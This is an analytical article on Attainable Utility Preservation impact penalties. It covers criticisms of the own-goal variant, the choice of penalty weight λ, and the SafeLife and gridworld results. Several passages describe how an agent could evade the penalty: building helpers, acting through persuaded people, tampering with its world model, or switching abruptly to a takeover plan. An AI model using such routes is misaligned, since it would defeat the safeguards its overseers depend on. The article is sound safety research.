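The agent receives a penalty proportional to how good its current state is for its task. Shah thought this resembled satisficing, where an agent settles for a result that is good enough, or quantilization, where it picks at random from the best few percent of its actions. Both are simpler, and Shah would rather use one of them.

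### Side effects that the task ignores

Turner and colleagues also tried the task's own reward as the auxiliary reward in SafeLife, after a reviewer suggested it. The agent earned about as much reward as PPO and caused about as many side effects. They explained that changes in its attainable utility did not correlate with side effects.

This is expected, because the task rewards ignore green cells. An agent that destroys a green pattern can usually still place its gray cells or remove its red ones, so its ability to do the task doesn't change.

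The SafeLife test seems to have changed only the auxiliary reward, so it doesn't test the later revisions. Those revisions would be unlikely to help with side effects, because the final formula doesn't count losses. The workshop robot from the cable example would incur no penalty for toppling the vase, because its task at the workbench doesn't involve vases.

One of Krakovna's main objections was that the own-goal penalty can't prevent side effects even in principle. Random auxiliary rewards can cover many of the outcomes people care about, and a penalty on decreases then protects those outcomes. She added that if the agent's reward did reflect everything people care about, they wouldn't need an impact measure.

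In her example of an AI that designs viruses, the own-goal penalty would apply when the AI reads biology textbooks, which make it better at its job, but not when it lets a virus escape. Even if the resulting pandemic cut off the AI's electricity and ruined its own prospects, the final formula would not penalize that loss.

Turner agreed that the variant was wildly inappropriate for problems like SafeLife, but he had not designed it for them. In SafeLife, the agent has nobody to take power from. People can affect a level only through the agent, so the agent protects their options by protecting its own. The own-goal penalty is meant for a superintelligent agent that shares the world with people, where Turner considered loss of control the greater danger. He argued that if a method could not stop such an agent from seeking power, it could not handle both power-seeking and smaller side effects,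 so he worked on power-seeking first.

Krakovna was not convinced by this division. She wrote that if someone cares only about green patterns and can't make new ones, an agent that destroys them all has caused a catastrophe for that person, whether or not it sought power. She also warned that Turner's successful results with other auxiliary rewards were unlikely to carry over to this variant, and that readers could easily miss this because he presented the variant as a way of scaling up the same method.

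### Pursuing a goal without getting better at it

Krakovna also had a more basic objection, that the task reward pushes the agent to increase its attainable utility while the penalty pushes it not to. She thought the agent wouldn't be useful with either a small penalty weight, which would leave it just optimizing its reward, or a large one, which would make it do nothing.

Shah doubted that the variant's instruction, to optimize for something without becoming more able to optimize for it, makes sense. Optimizing for something over time includes acting now so that there can be more of it later, which is what becoming more able to optimize for it means. The instruction therefore leaves only actions that pay off immediately. An agent that followed it would have to be short-sighted, and Shah considered such an agent too limited to be useful.

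Turner replied with an example about a factory manager. The owner asks for a lot of paperclips this month but threatens to fire the manager for increasing production capacity or upgrading the machines. The manager can still plan ahead and prevent problems. Turner then compared three plans:

- Make ten paperclips a day.
- Make ten paperclips a day, but also take over the planet and control a conglomerate that could make millions and never does.
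- Take over the planet and make millions of paperclips a day.

The first two plans produce the same number of paperclips and differ only in what the planner could do. Turner took this to show that ability is a natural concept, separate from output and from any particular formula.

Shah answered that the manager understands the instruction only because the owner has named two forbidden things, and that even then its limits are unclear. Shah asked whether the manager may repair a broken machine, buy another factory, make the workers stay longer, use propaganda to persuade other people to hand over their paperclips, or switch to a different source of steel to reduce defects. Shah also asked what it would mean to work on curing cancer without becoming more able to cure it. Turner called these good questions and put off a full answer, but still had an intuition that the idea had some merit.

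The final formula answers some of them, but badly. Suppose the factory robot's machine is broken and repairing it takes one step. The robot's prospects are 9 if it waits and 10 once the machine works, and the disadvantage of inaction is 0.9. The penalty for the repair is 1.11λ, the same as the penalty for doubling the robot's output, although the owner would welcome the repair and might fire a manager for the doubling.

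The formula separates Turner's first two plans, because it penalizes the robot for acquiring capacity it never uses but not for making widgets at its present rate. This helps less than it seems to, because an agent that wants paperclips has no reason to take over the planet and then leave the factories idle. The hard cases are those in which the agent must become more capable in order to do its job better.

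A reader of Turner's proposal gave an example that doesn't involve power. The agent can repeat an action that gives a reward of 1 and changes nothing, or follow a longer plan that gives no reward until its last step, which gives more than repeating the action would have. The reader expected the own-goal agent to keep repeating the easy action, even if the longer plan required few resources.

As an illustrative calculation, suppose a robot with γ = 0.99 can make a widget worth 1 in every step, or spend five steps on a clock that is worth 8 when finished. Clocks are worth more per step. But a robot with a half-built clock can expect more future reward than one that hasn't started, so each of the four steps before the last incurs a penalty of λ / γ. Making widgets incurs none, so the robot makes widgets instead once λ exceeds about 0.70. The formula treats a half-built clock like an upgrade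 to the robot, even though it gives the robot no power over anyone.

Turner granted that an optimal agent must give up some performance for safety, but pointed out that the AUP agents had earned more reward than PPO in SafeLife. Those agents used a learned auxiliary reward, though, so their results are weak evidence about this variant. In the same reply, Turner said he was sympathetic to the view that using the agent's own reward wasn't quite right.

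Shah also thought the variant gave up the main attraction of AUP, its use of goals other than the agent's own as a proxy for power. Shah expected that removing those goals would leave an instruction to optimize for R but not for long-term R.

### Turner's estimates and later view

Turner proposed the variant in a 2020 series of essays. At the end of the series, he published how likely he thought several of his claims were.

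| Claim | Turner's probability |
|---|---|
| Some version of AUP solves side effects for a very wide range of real tasks and less-than-human agents | 65% |
| For superhuman agents, penalizing gains at the agent's own goal is better than penalizing gains at other goals | 65% |
| The catastrophic convergence conjecture is true | 70% |
| If it is, an agent penalized for gaining power in the intuitive sense would not cause a catastrophe | 85% |
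| A simple formula exists that avoids catastrophe, assuming the agent really pursues the reward it is given | 25% |

Multiplying the third and fourth figures gives a probability of about 60% that the conjecture is true and the idea works. That is more than twice the probability he gave to a simple formula, so he mainly doubted that anyone could write the idea down. He told a commenter that he did not consider the final formula safe for a highly capable AI and that nobody should use it in one, though he thought it had some chance of working.

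Turner and Stuart Armstrong drew opposite conclusions from AUP's history. Turner wrote that critics had repeatedly declared AUP doomed, but each time the problem had come from a design choice he could change, so he expected the remaining problems to be fixable too. Armstrong replied, half joking, that he had found a way to break an impact measure each time people declared one sound. He hoped AUP could work for superintelligent agents but expected it wouldn't. The revisions give Armstrong's view some support, since leaving out immediate reward solved a problem that the first revision had created, and the new divisor made the penalty insensitive to the size of a gain. Krakovna also took the number of fixes as a sign that more problems would follow, and suspected that a simpler version of the idea would give better intuitions.

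Turner was not very excited about using impact measures to restrain advanced AI. He valued the research mostly because it made people less confused about power, and he thought trying to repair the formula taught them how incentives to seek power reappear.

In the AXRP (2021) interview, Alex Turner leaned towards thinking that there is no clean way to stop an agent from wanting power by giving it a utility function to maximize. He thought some measure of an agent's ability to achieve its main goal might still make sense, which would let designers penalize an enormous increase in that ability without penalizing the agent for making widgets. But he also said that maximizing an objective seemed the wrong frame for producing the kind of alignment people want from a transformative AI. This doubt applies to every version of AUP.

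More recent work keeps the auxiliary goals separate from the agent's own goal. Nayebi suggests auxiliary utilities such as whether people can still reach the shutdown button or whether the power supply is intact. The proofs only require these utilities to be diverse and to differ from the others in the design, including the one for the task. The penalty takes priority over the task in that design, so if the task's utility were also the auxiliary one, the agent would have to avoid changing its ability to do the task before it could consider doing it.

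## Whether any penalty weight separates useful plans from dangerous ones

If the penalty weight λ is high enough, an AUP agent does nothing, and if λ is close to zero, it pursues its task as though there were no penalty. AUP works only if some value in between leads the agent to a plan that is both useful and safe. Designers can offset uniformly small penalties by raising λ, so the size of the penalties matters less than the ratio of the penalties for dangerous plans to the penalties for useful ones.

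### How λ decides between plans

TurnTrout (2020), in *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?*, treated the choice of λ as a question about whole plans. Each plan earns a total task reward u and has a total penalty I, which is the discounted sum of its AUP penalties before λ multiplies them. The agent picks the plan with the highest u − λI. Suppose plan B earns more than plan A but also has a larger penalty. The agent prefers B once λ falls below

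(u_B − u_A) / (I_B − I_A)

The choice between two plans depends only on the extra reward and extra penalty of one over the other. In TurnTrout's analogy, a person can mow a lawn for $20 in one hour or deliver newspapers for $45 in four. Delivering newspapers pays $11.25 an hour, but compared with mowing, it pays only $25 more for three more hours of work. Someone who values an hour at $10 should therefore mow the lawn.

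The same rule applies to an agent with three plans. The numbers are invented, and rewards lie between 0 and 1.

| Plan | Task reward | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Useful plan | 0.6 | 1 |
| Dangerous plan | 1 | 10 |

The useful plan scores higher than doing nothing once λ falls below 0.6. The dangerous plan scores higher than the useful one only when λ falls below 0.4 / 9, or about 0.044. Designers who start with λ at 1 and lower it slowly will see the agent do nothing and then carry out the useful plan. They would have to lower λ from 0.6 by a further factor of 13.5 before the agent chose the dangerous plan.

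Let the useful plan have reward u and penalty I, and the dangerous plan a higher reward v and penalty J. The two switches are then a factor of

u / (v − u) × (J / I − 1)

apart. This is above 1 only if J / I is larger than v / u. In other words, the dangerous plan's penalty has to exceed the useful plan's by a larger factor than its reward does.

Designers can make it easier to find a penalty weight that separates useful plans from dangerous ones by limiting what a dangerous plan could gain. Armstrong and Levinstein want the task reward to have an upper limit that the AI can easily come close to reaching. If the useful plan earns 0.99 and nothing can earn more than 1, the dangerous plan's penalty has to be only slightly more than 1% larger than the useful plan's for some weight to separate them. Without a limit, no fixed ratio between the two penalties guarantees that such a weight exists.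 A commenter on TurnTrout's post imagined a plan with an impact of 10^50 and a utility of 10^1000, and TurnTrout replied that the argument assumes utility between 0 and 1.

### Turner's condition for many plans

A real agent chooses among far more than three plans. TurnTrout's theorem covers any finite number of them and uses four quantities:

- u_low, the lowest reward the designers would accept
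- u_high, a higher reward that some acceptable plan earns
- I_sat, the largest penalty among plans that earn between u_low and u_high, leaving out any plan that another beats on reward without a larger penalty
- I_cat, the smallest penalty of any catastrophic plan

When λ has fallen to (u_high − u_low) / I_sat, the plan that earns u_high loses at most u_high − u_low to its penalty. It keeps at least u_low, so no plan that earns less than u_low can beat it. A catastrophe, meanwhile, can earn at most 1 − u_low more than an acceptable plan, and its penalty is larger by at least I_cat − I_sat. The agent therefore has no reason to prefer it until λ falls below (1 − u_low) / (I_cat − I_sat). Dividing one value of λ by the other gives the width of the safe range:

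(I_cat / I_sat − 1) × (u_high − u_low) / (1 − u_low)

If this width is above 1, designers who gradually lower λ from a high enough start will reach an acceptable plan before a catastrophic one. In TurnTrout's example, the acceptable plans earn rewards between 0.4 and 0.7, and every catastrophe has at least ten times their penalty. The width is then 9 × 0.3 / 0.6 = 4.5. With the same rewards, a penalty ratio of 3 reduces the width to 1, and the guarantee no longer holds.

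The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a safe range may exist even where the theorem can't guarantee one. TurnTrout concedes that designers' estimates of the ratio will be informal, but considers this better than hoping the penalty is severe enough. The theorem assumes a measure that gives catastrophes much larger penalties than useful plans, and doesn't show that AUP is one.

### Lowering λ without skipping the safe range

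A wide range of workable weights helps only if designers start above it and lower the weight in small enough steps. TurnTrout warns against starting at λ = 1 just because it looks moderate, since whether it is moderate depends on the penalty's units. He suggests starting at 1 divided by the impact of making one paperclip.

How small the steps in λ must be also depends on the units. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* notes that lowering λ by a fixed amount might always jump from inaction to unsafe behavior. In the three-plan example, suppose every penalty were 100 times larger. The useful plan would then be best for λ between 0.00044 and 0.006, and designers who lowered λ from 1 in steps of 0.1 would skip that range by going from 0.1 straight to zero. Halving λ each time would avoid this, because halving cannot skip a range whose ends differ by a factor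 of 13.5.

Armstrong and Levinstein warned in 2015 that designers might take a million steps through penalty weights at which the AI does nothing, then skip every safe weight in the next step. Overman and Bayati use an AUP-like penalty with other scores in place of Q-values, and they adjust its weight, λ, automatically from observed losses.

### From inaction straight to danger

Careful steps can't help if there is no safe range. Suppose the dangerous plan's penalty is 1.5 instead of 10, with everything else in the example unchanged. The dangerous plan then has 1.5 times the useful plan's penalty and 1.67 times its reward. The table gives u − λI for each plan.

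| λ | Do nothing | Useful plan | Dangerous plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| 0.65 | 0 | −0.05 | 0.03 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

As the penalty weight λ falls, the agent switches from doing nothing to the dangerous plan at λ = 0.67. The useful plan becomes better than doing nothing only below λ = 0.6, where the dangerous plan already scores higher than the useful one. No value of λ therefore makes the useful plan the best choice.

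A hard limit on the total penalty would work here, since an agent told to earn as much reward as it can with a penalty of at most 1.2 would choose the useful plan. TurnTrout proves that every plan is best under some limit unless another plan earns more reward without a larger penalty, or the same reward with a smaller one. As the example shows, a plan that some limit would select may not be selected by any weight. He still prefers a weight, partly because it tends to leave more room before the first catastrophe. When the dangerous plan's penalty is 10, the limits that select the useful plan range from 1 to 10, a factor of 10, while the weights that select it span a factor of 13.5.

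Neither method works if the dangerous plan has the smaller penalty. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. One reaction might produce a lot of harmless oxygen, and another a little toxic waste. If both make the same amount of product, the AI chooses the toxic reaction at any positive λ low enough for production to continue. A penalty on mass is cruder than AUP, but AUP has the same problem whenever a harmless change affects the AI's ability to achieve its auxiliary goals more than a harmful one does.

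### How better planning moves the ratio

A better planner may find a way to do its task that incurs a smaller penalty. In the original three-plan example, halving the useful plan's penalty would raise the ratio from 10 to 20, and the agent would choose the useful plan over a range of λ about twice as wide.

But the same search can also find dangerous plans with smaller penalties. The workshop robot shows how this narrows the range. With γ = 0.99, it earns 0.8 for stepping round the cable and 1.0 for yanking it and toppling the vase. Suppose that doing nothing earns 0 and that nothing later depends on the choice. The table shows what happens as the robot gets better at replacing the vase. (This is an illustrative calculation, with penalties scaled as in the 2019 formula.)

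| Soonest the robot could be beside a new vase | Penalty for yanking ÷ penalty for stepping round | Values of λ at which it steps round |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 50 | 0.4 to 80 |
| 15 steps | 5.7 | 4.2 to 80 |
| 6 steps | 1.5 | 40 to 80 |
| 5 steps | 1 | None |

If the robot needs 15 steps to replace the vase, designers can stop it from yanking the cable and breaking the vase by raising the penalty weight λ to 10. But if it needs only five steps, it can get a new vase as quickly as it could reach the old one after stepping round the cable. The two actions then have equal penalties and yanking earns more reward, so no value of λ makes the robot prefer to step round the cable.

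The theorem's weak point is therefore I_cat, the smallest penalty of any catastrophe. Designers can estimate it only from catastrophes they have thought of, and a planner that considers more plans may find a catastrophic one with a smaller penalty.

The ratio can also fall when both penalties rise. Armstrong and Levinstein considered this the main failure of tuning the weight. The mere fact that an AI had acted might become news, and people's reactions could affect economic policy, philosophy or the future of AI. An agent that foresees these consequences might find that every action has a large impact. Suppose the consequences add 20 to the penalties of 1 and 10 in the three-plan example. The useful plan's penalty is now 21 and the dangerous plan's is 30, a ratio of 1.43, so the agent again switches directly from inaction to the dangerous plan as λ falls. An agent that didn't foresee the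 news would still compute penalties of 1 and 10, and a suitable λ would lead it to choose the useful plan.

Long tasks can also leave no safe range of penalty weights. If an ordinary step has a penalty of 0.01 and some serious damage adds 0.5, then, ignoring discounting, a safe 20-step plan has a total penalty of 0.2 and a dangerous one has 0.7. Over 100 steps, the totals are 1 and 1.5, the same as in the example with no safe range.

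A strong planner might also gain power without adding much to its own measured abilities. *Low impact agency* discusses an agent that builds a helper, which then acts outside the agent's control. AUP measures what the original agent can attain, so the helper could become powerful without the penalty rising to match. The agent might instead persuade a person to act for it. Acting through others evades a penalty on gains, but a helper that reduced the original agent's abilities would still trigger the penalty on losses.

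The agent might even alter its world model so that a dangerous plan appears to have little impact. *Low impact agency* argues that the incentive to do this is stronger than the incentive to tamper with a reward signal, because a falsely low penalty would free the agent to pursue its goals in the real world. Armstrong and Levinstein counter that an agent committed to low impact would want later versions of itself to stay committed, but they don't find this argument fully reassuring.

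Designers also have to know when to stop lowering λ. *Low impact agency* points out that the agent may know of long-term effects that the designers can't foresee. They could settle on a value because the agent's plan looks useful, without realizing that the plan is dangerous. Simulating plans before the agent acts would help only with harms that the simulation reveals and the designers understand.

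### What the λ experiments measured

Turner and colleagues varied the penalty weight λ for the model-free agent in the 2019 gridworlds. When λ was above 1, the agent never ended an episode by reaching the goal. In Options, the gridworld with the crate, the agent caused the side effect again when λ was small. They wrote that designers can "seemingly" lower λ until the agent becomes effective, which would reduce the risk of deploying one that isn't cautious enough.

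These results fit the theory, but the gridworlds made the separation easy. Pushing the crate into the corner only shortened the route, and at γ = 0.996 each step saved raises the value of the final reward by only 0.4%. The harmful plan's penalty therefore had to be only slightly larger than the safe plan's. The test would be harder if the harmful plan earned far more than the safe one.

Behavior varies more in SafeLife, the game with fragile green patterns. Turner and colleagues trained agents on append-still-easy with four final values of λ. The last column is calculated from their averages.

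| Final λ | Side-effect score | Task reward | Side effects per 10 points of reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty (PPO) | 4.25 | 31.4 | 1.35 |
| 0.1 | 2.19 | 30.9 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 12.1 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 3.2 | 1.06 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | None of either |

At λ = 0.1, the penalty was selective. It removed almost half of the side effects and reduced the agent's reward by less than 2%. Raising λ from 0.1 to 1 cut side effects by 84% and reward by 90%, so the agent was mostly doing less of everything, and at λ = 5 it stopped moving.

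A strong planner might respond differently to the same weights because it could search directly for a good low-penalty policy. The SafeLife agents learned their policies while λ rose from a small starting value, the reverse of the procedure Turner recommends. He explains in his thesis that raising λ gradually lets the agent learn its task before it has to avoid side effects. If λ becomes too large, the agent doesn't have time to adapt its policy and avoids the penalty by doing nothing. The agent may therefore have done nothing at λ = 5 because training failed to find a good low-penalty policy, not because none existed.

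The sweep is even less informative about the danger of low weights. The side-effect score rose gradually as λ fell, but each figure is an average over 15 training runs, which could hide abrupt changes in individual runs. The levels also offered no plan that, like a takeover, would earn much more reward for a small measured penalty, so the sweep could not test whether lowering λ would make an agent switch abruptly to one.

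### A test with three behaviors

Krakovna proposed a test that would include such a plan. She was criticizing the own-goal variant, but the test would suit any version of AUP. The agent can put a strawberry on a plate, put it there while also taking over the world, or do nothing. The agent would pass if it delivered the strawberry without the takeover at some value of λ, and fail if changing λ only switched it between taking over and doing nothing.

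The strawberry is a reference to a problem posed by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Low impact agency* describes the problem as getting an AI to put two strawberries, identical down to the cellular level, on a plate and do nothing else. The task is meant to require a very capable AI, so doing nothing would not count as success, unlike in the Correction gridworld.

Nobody appears to have published an attempt at Krakovna's test. She believed at the time that Armstrong was building gridworlds in which agents create helpers, and she wanted another environment that tested for power-seeking without helpers.

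An illustrative calculation suggests that the result would depend on how far-sighted the planner is. Suppose delivering the strawberry earns 0.9, and delivering it and taking over earns 1 in total, because nobody could then interfere with the delivery. Both plans incur a penalty of 0.05 for using up materials. The takeover takes 100 steps, destroys nothing, and remains possible if the agent waits. As explained earlier, the ability the agent gains from it can then add at most about 0.4 to the penalty at γ = 0.996, and about 0.01 at γ = 0.9999. The table uses these maximum values.

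| γ | Penalty with takeover ÷ penalty without | Values of λ at which the agent only delivers the strawberry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.996 | 9 | 0.25 to 18 |
| 0.9999 | 1.2 | 10 to 18 |

If designers found that λ = 1 worked for the less far-sighted agent and kept that weight for the more far-sighted one, the more far-sighted agent would take over. A useful version of the test would therefore vary the discount factor and the planner's strength along with λ, and report the range of weights that works for each agent.
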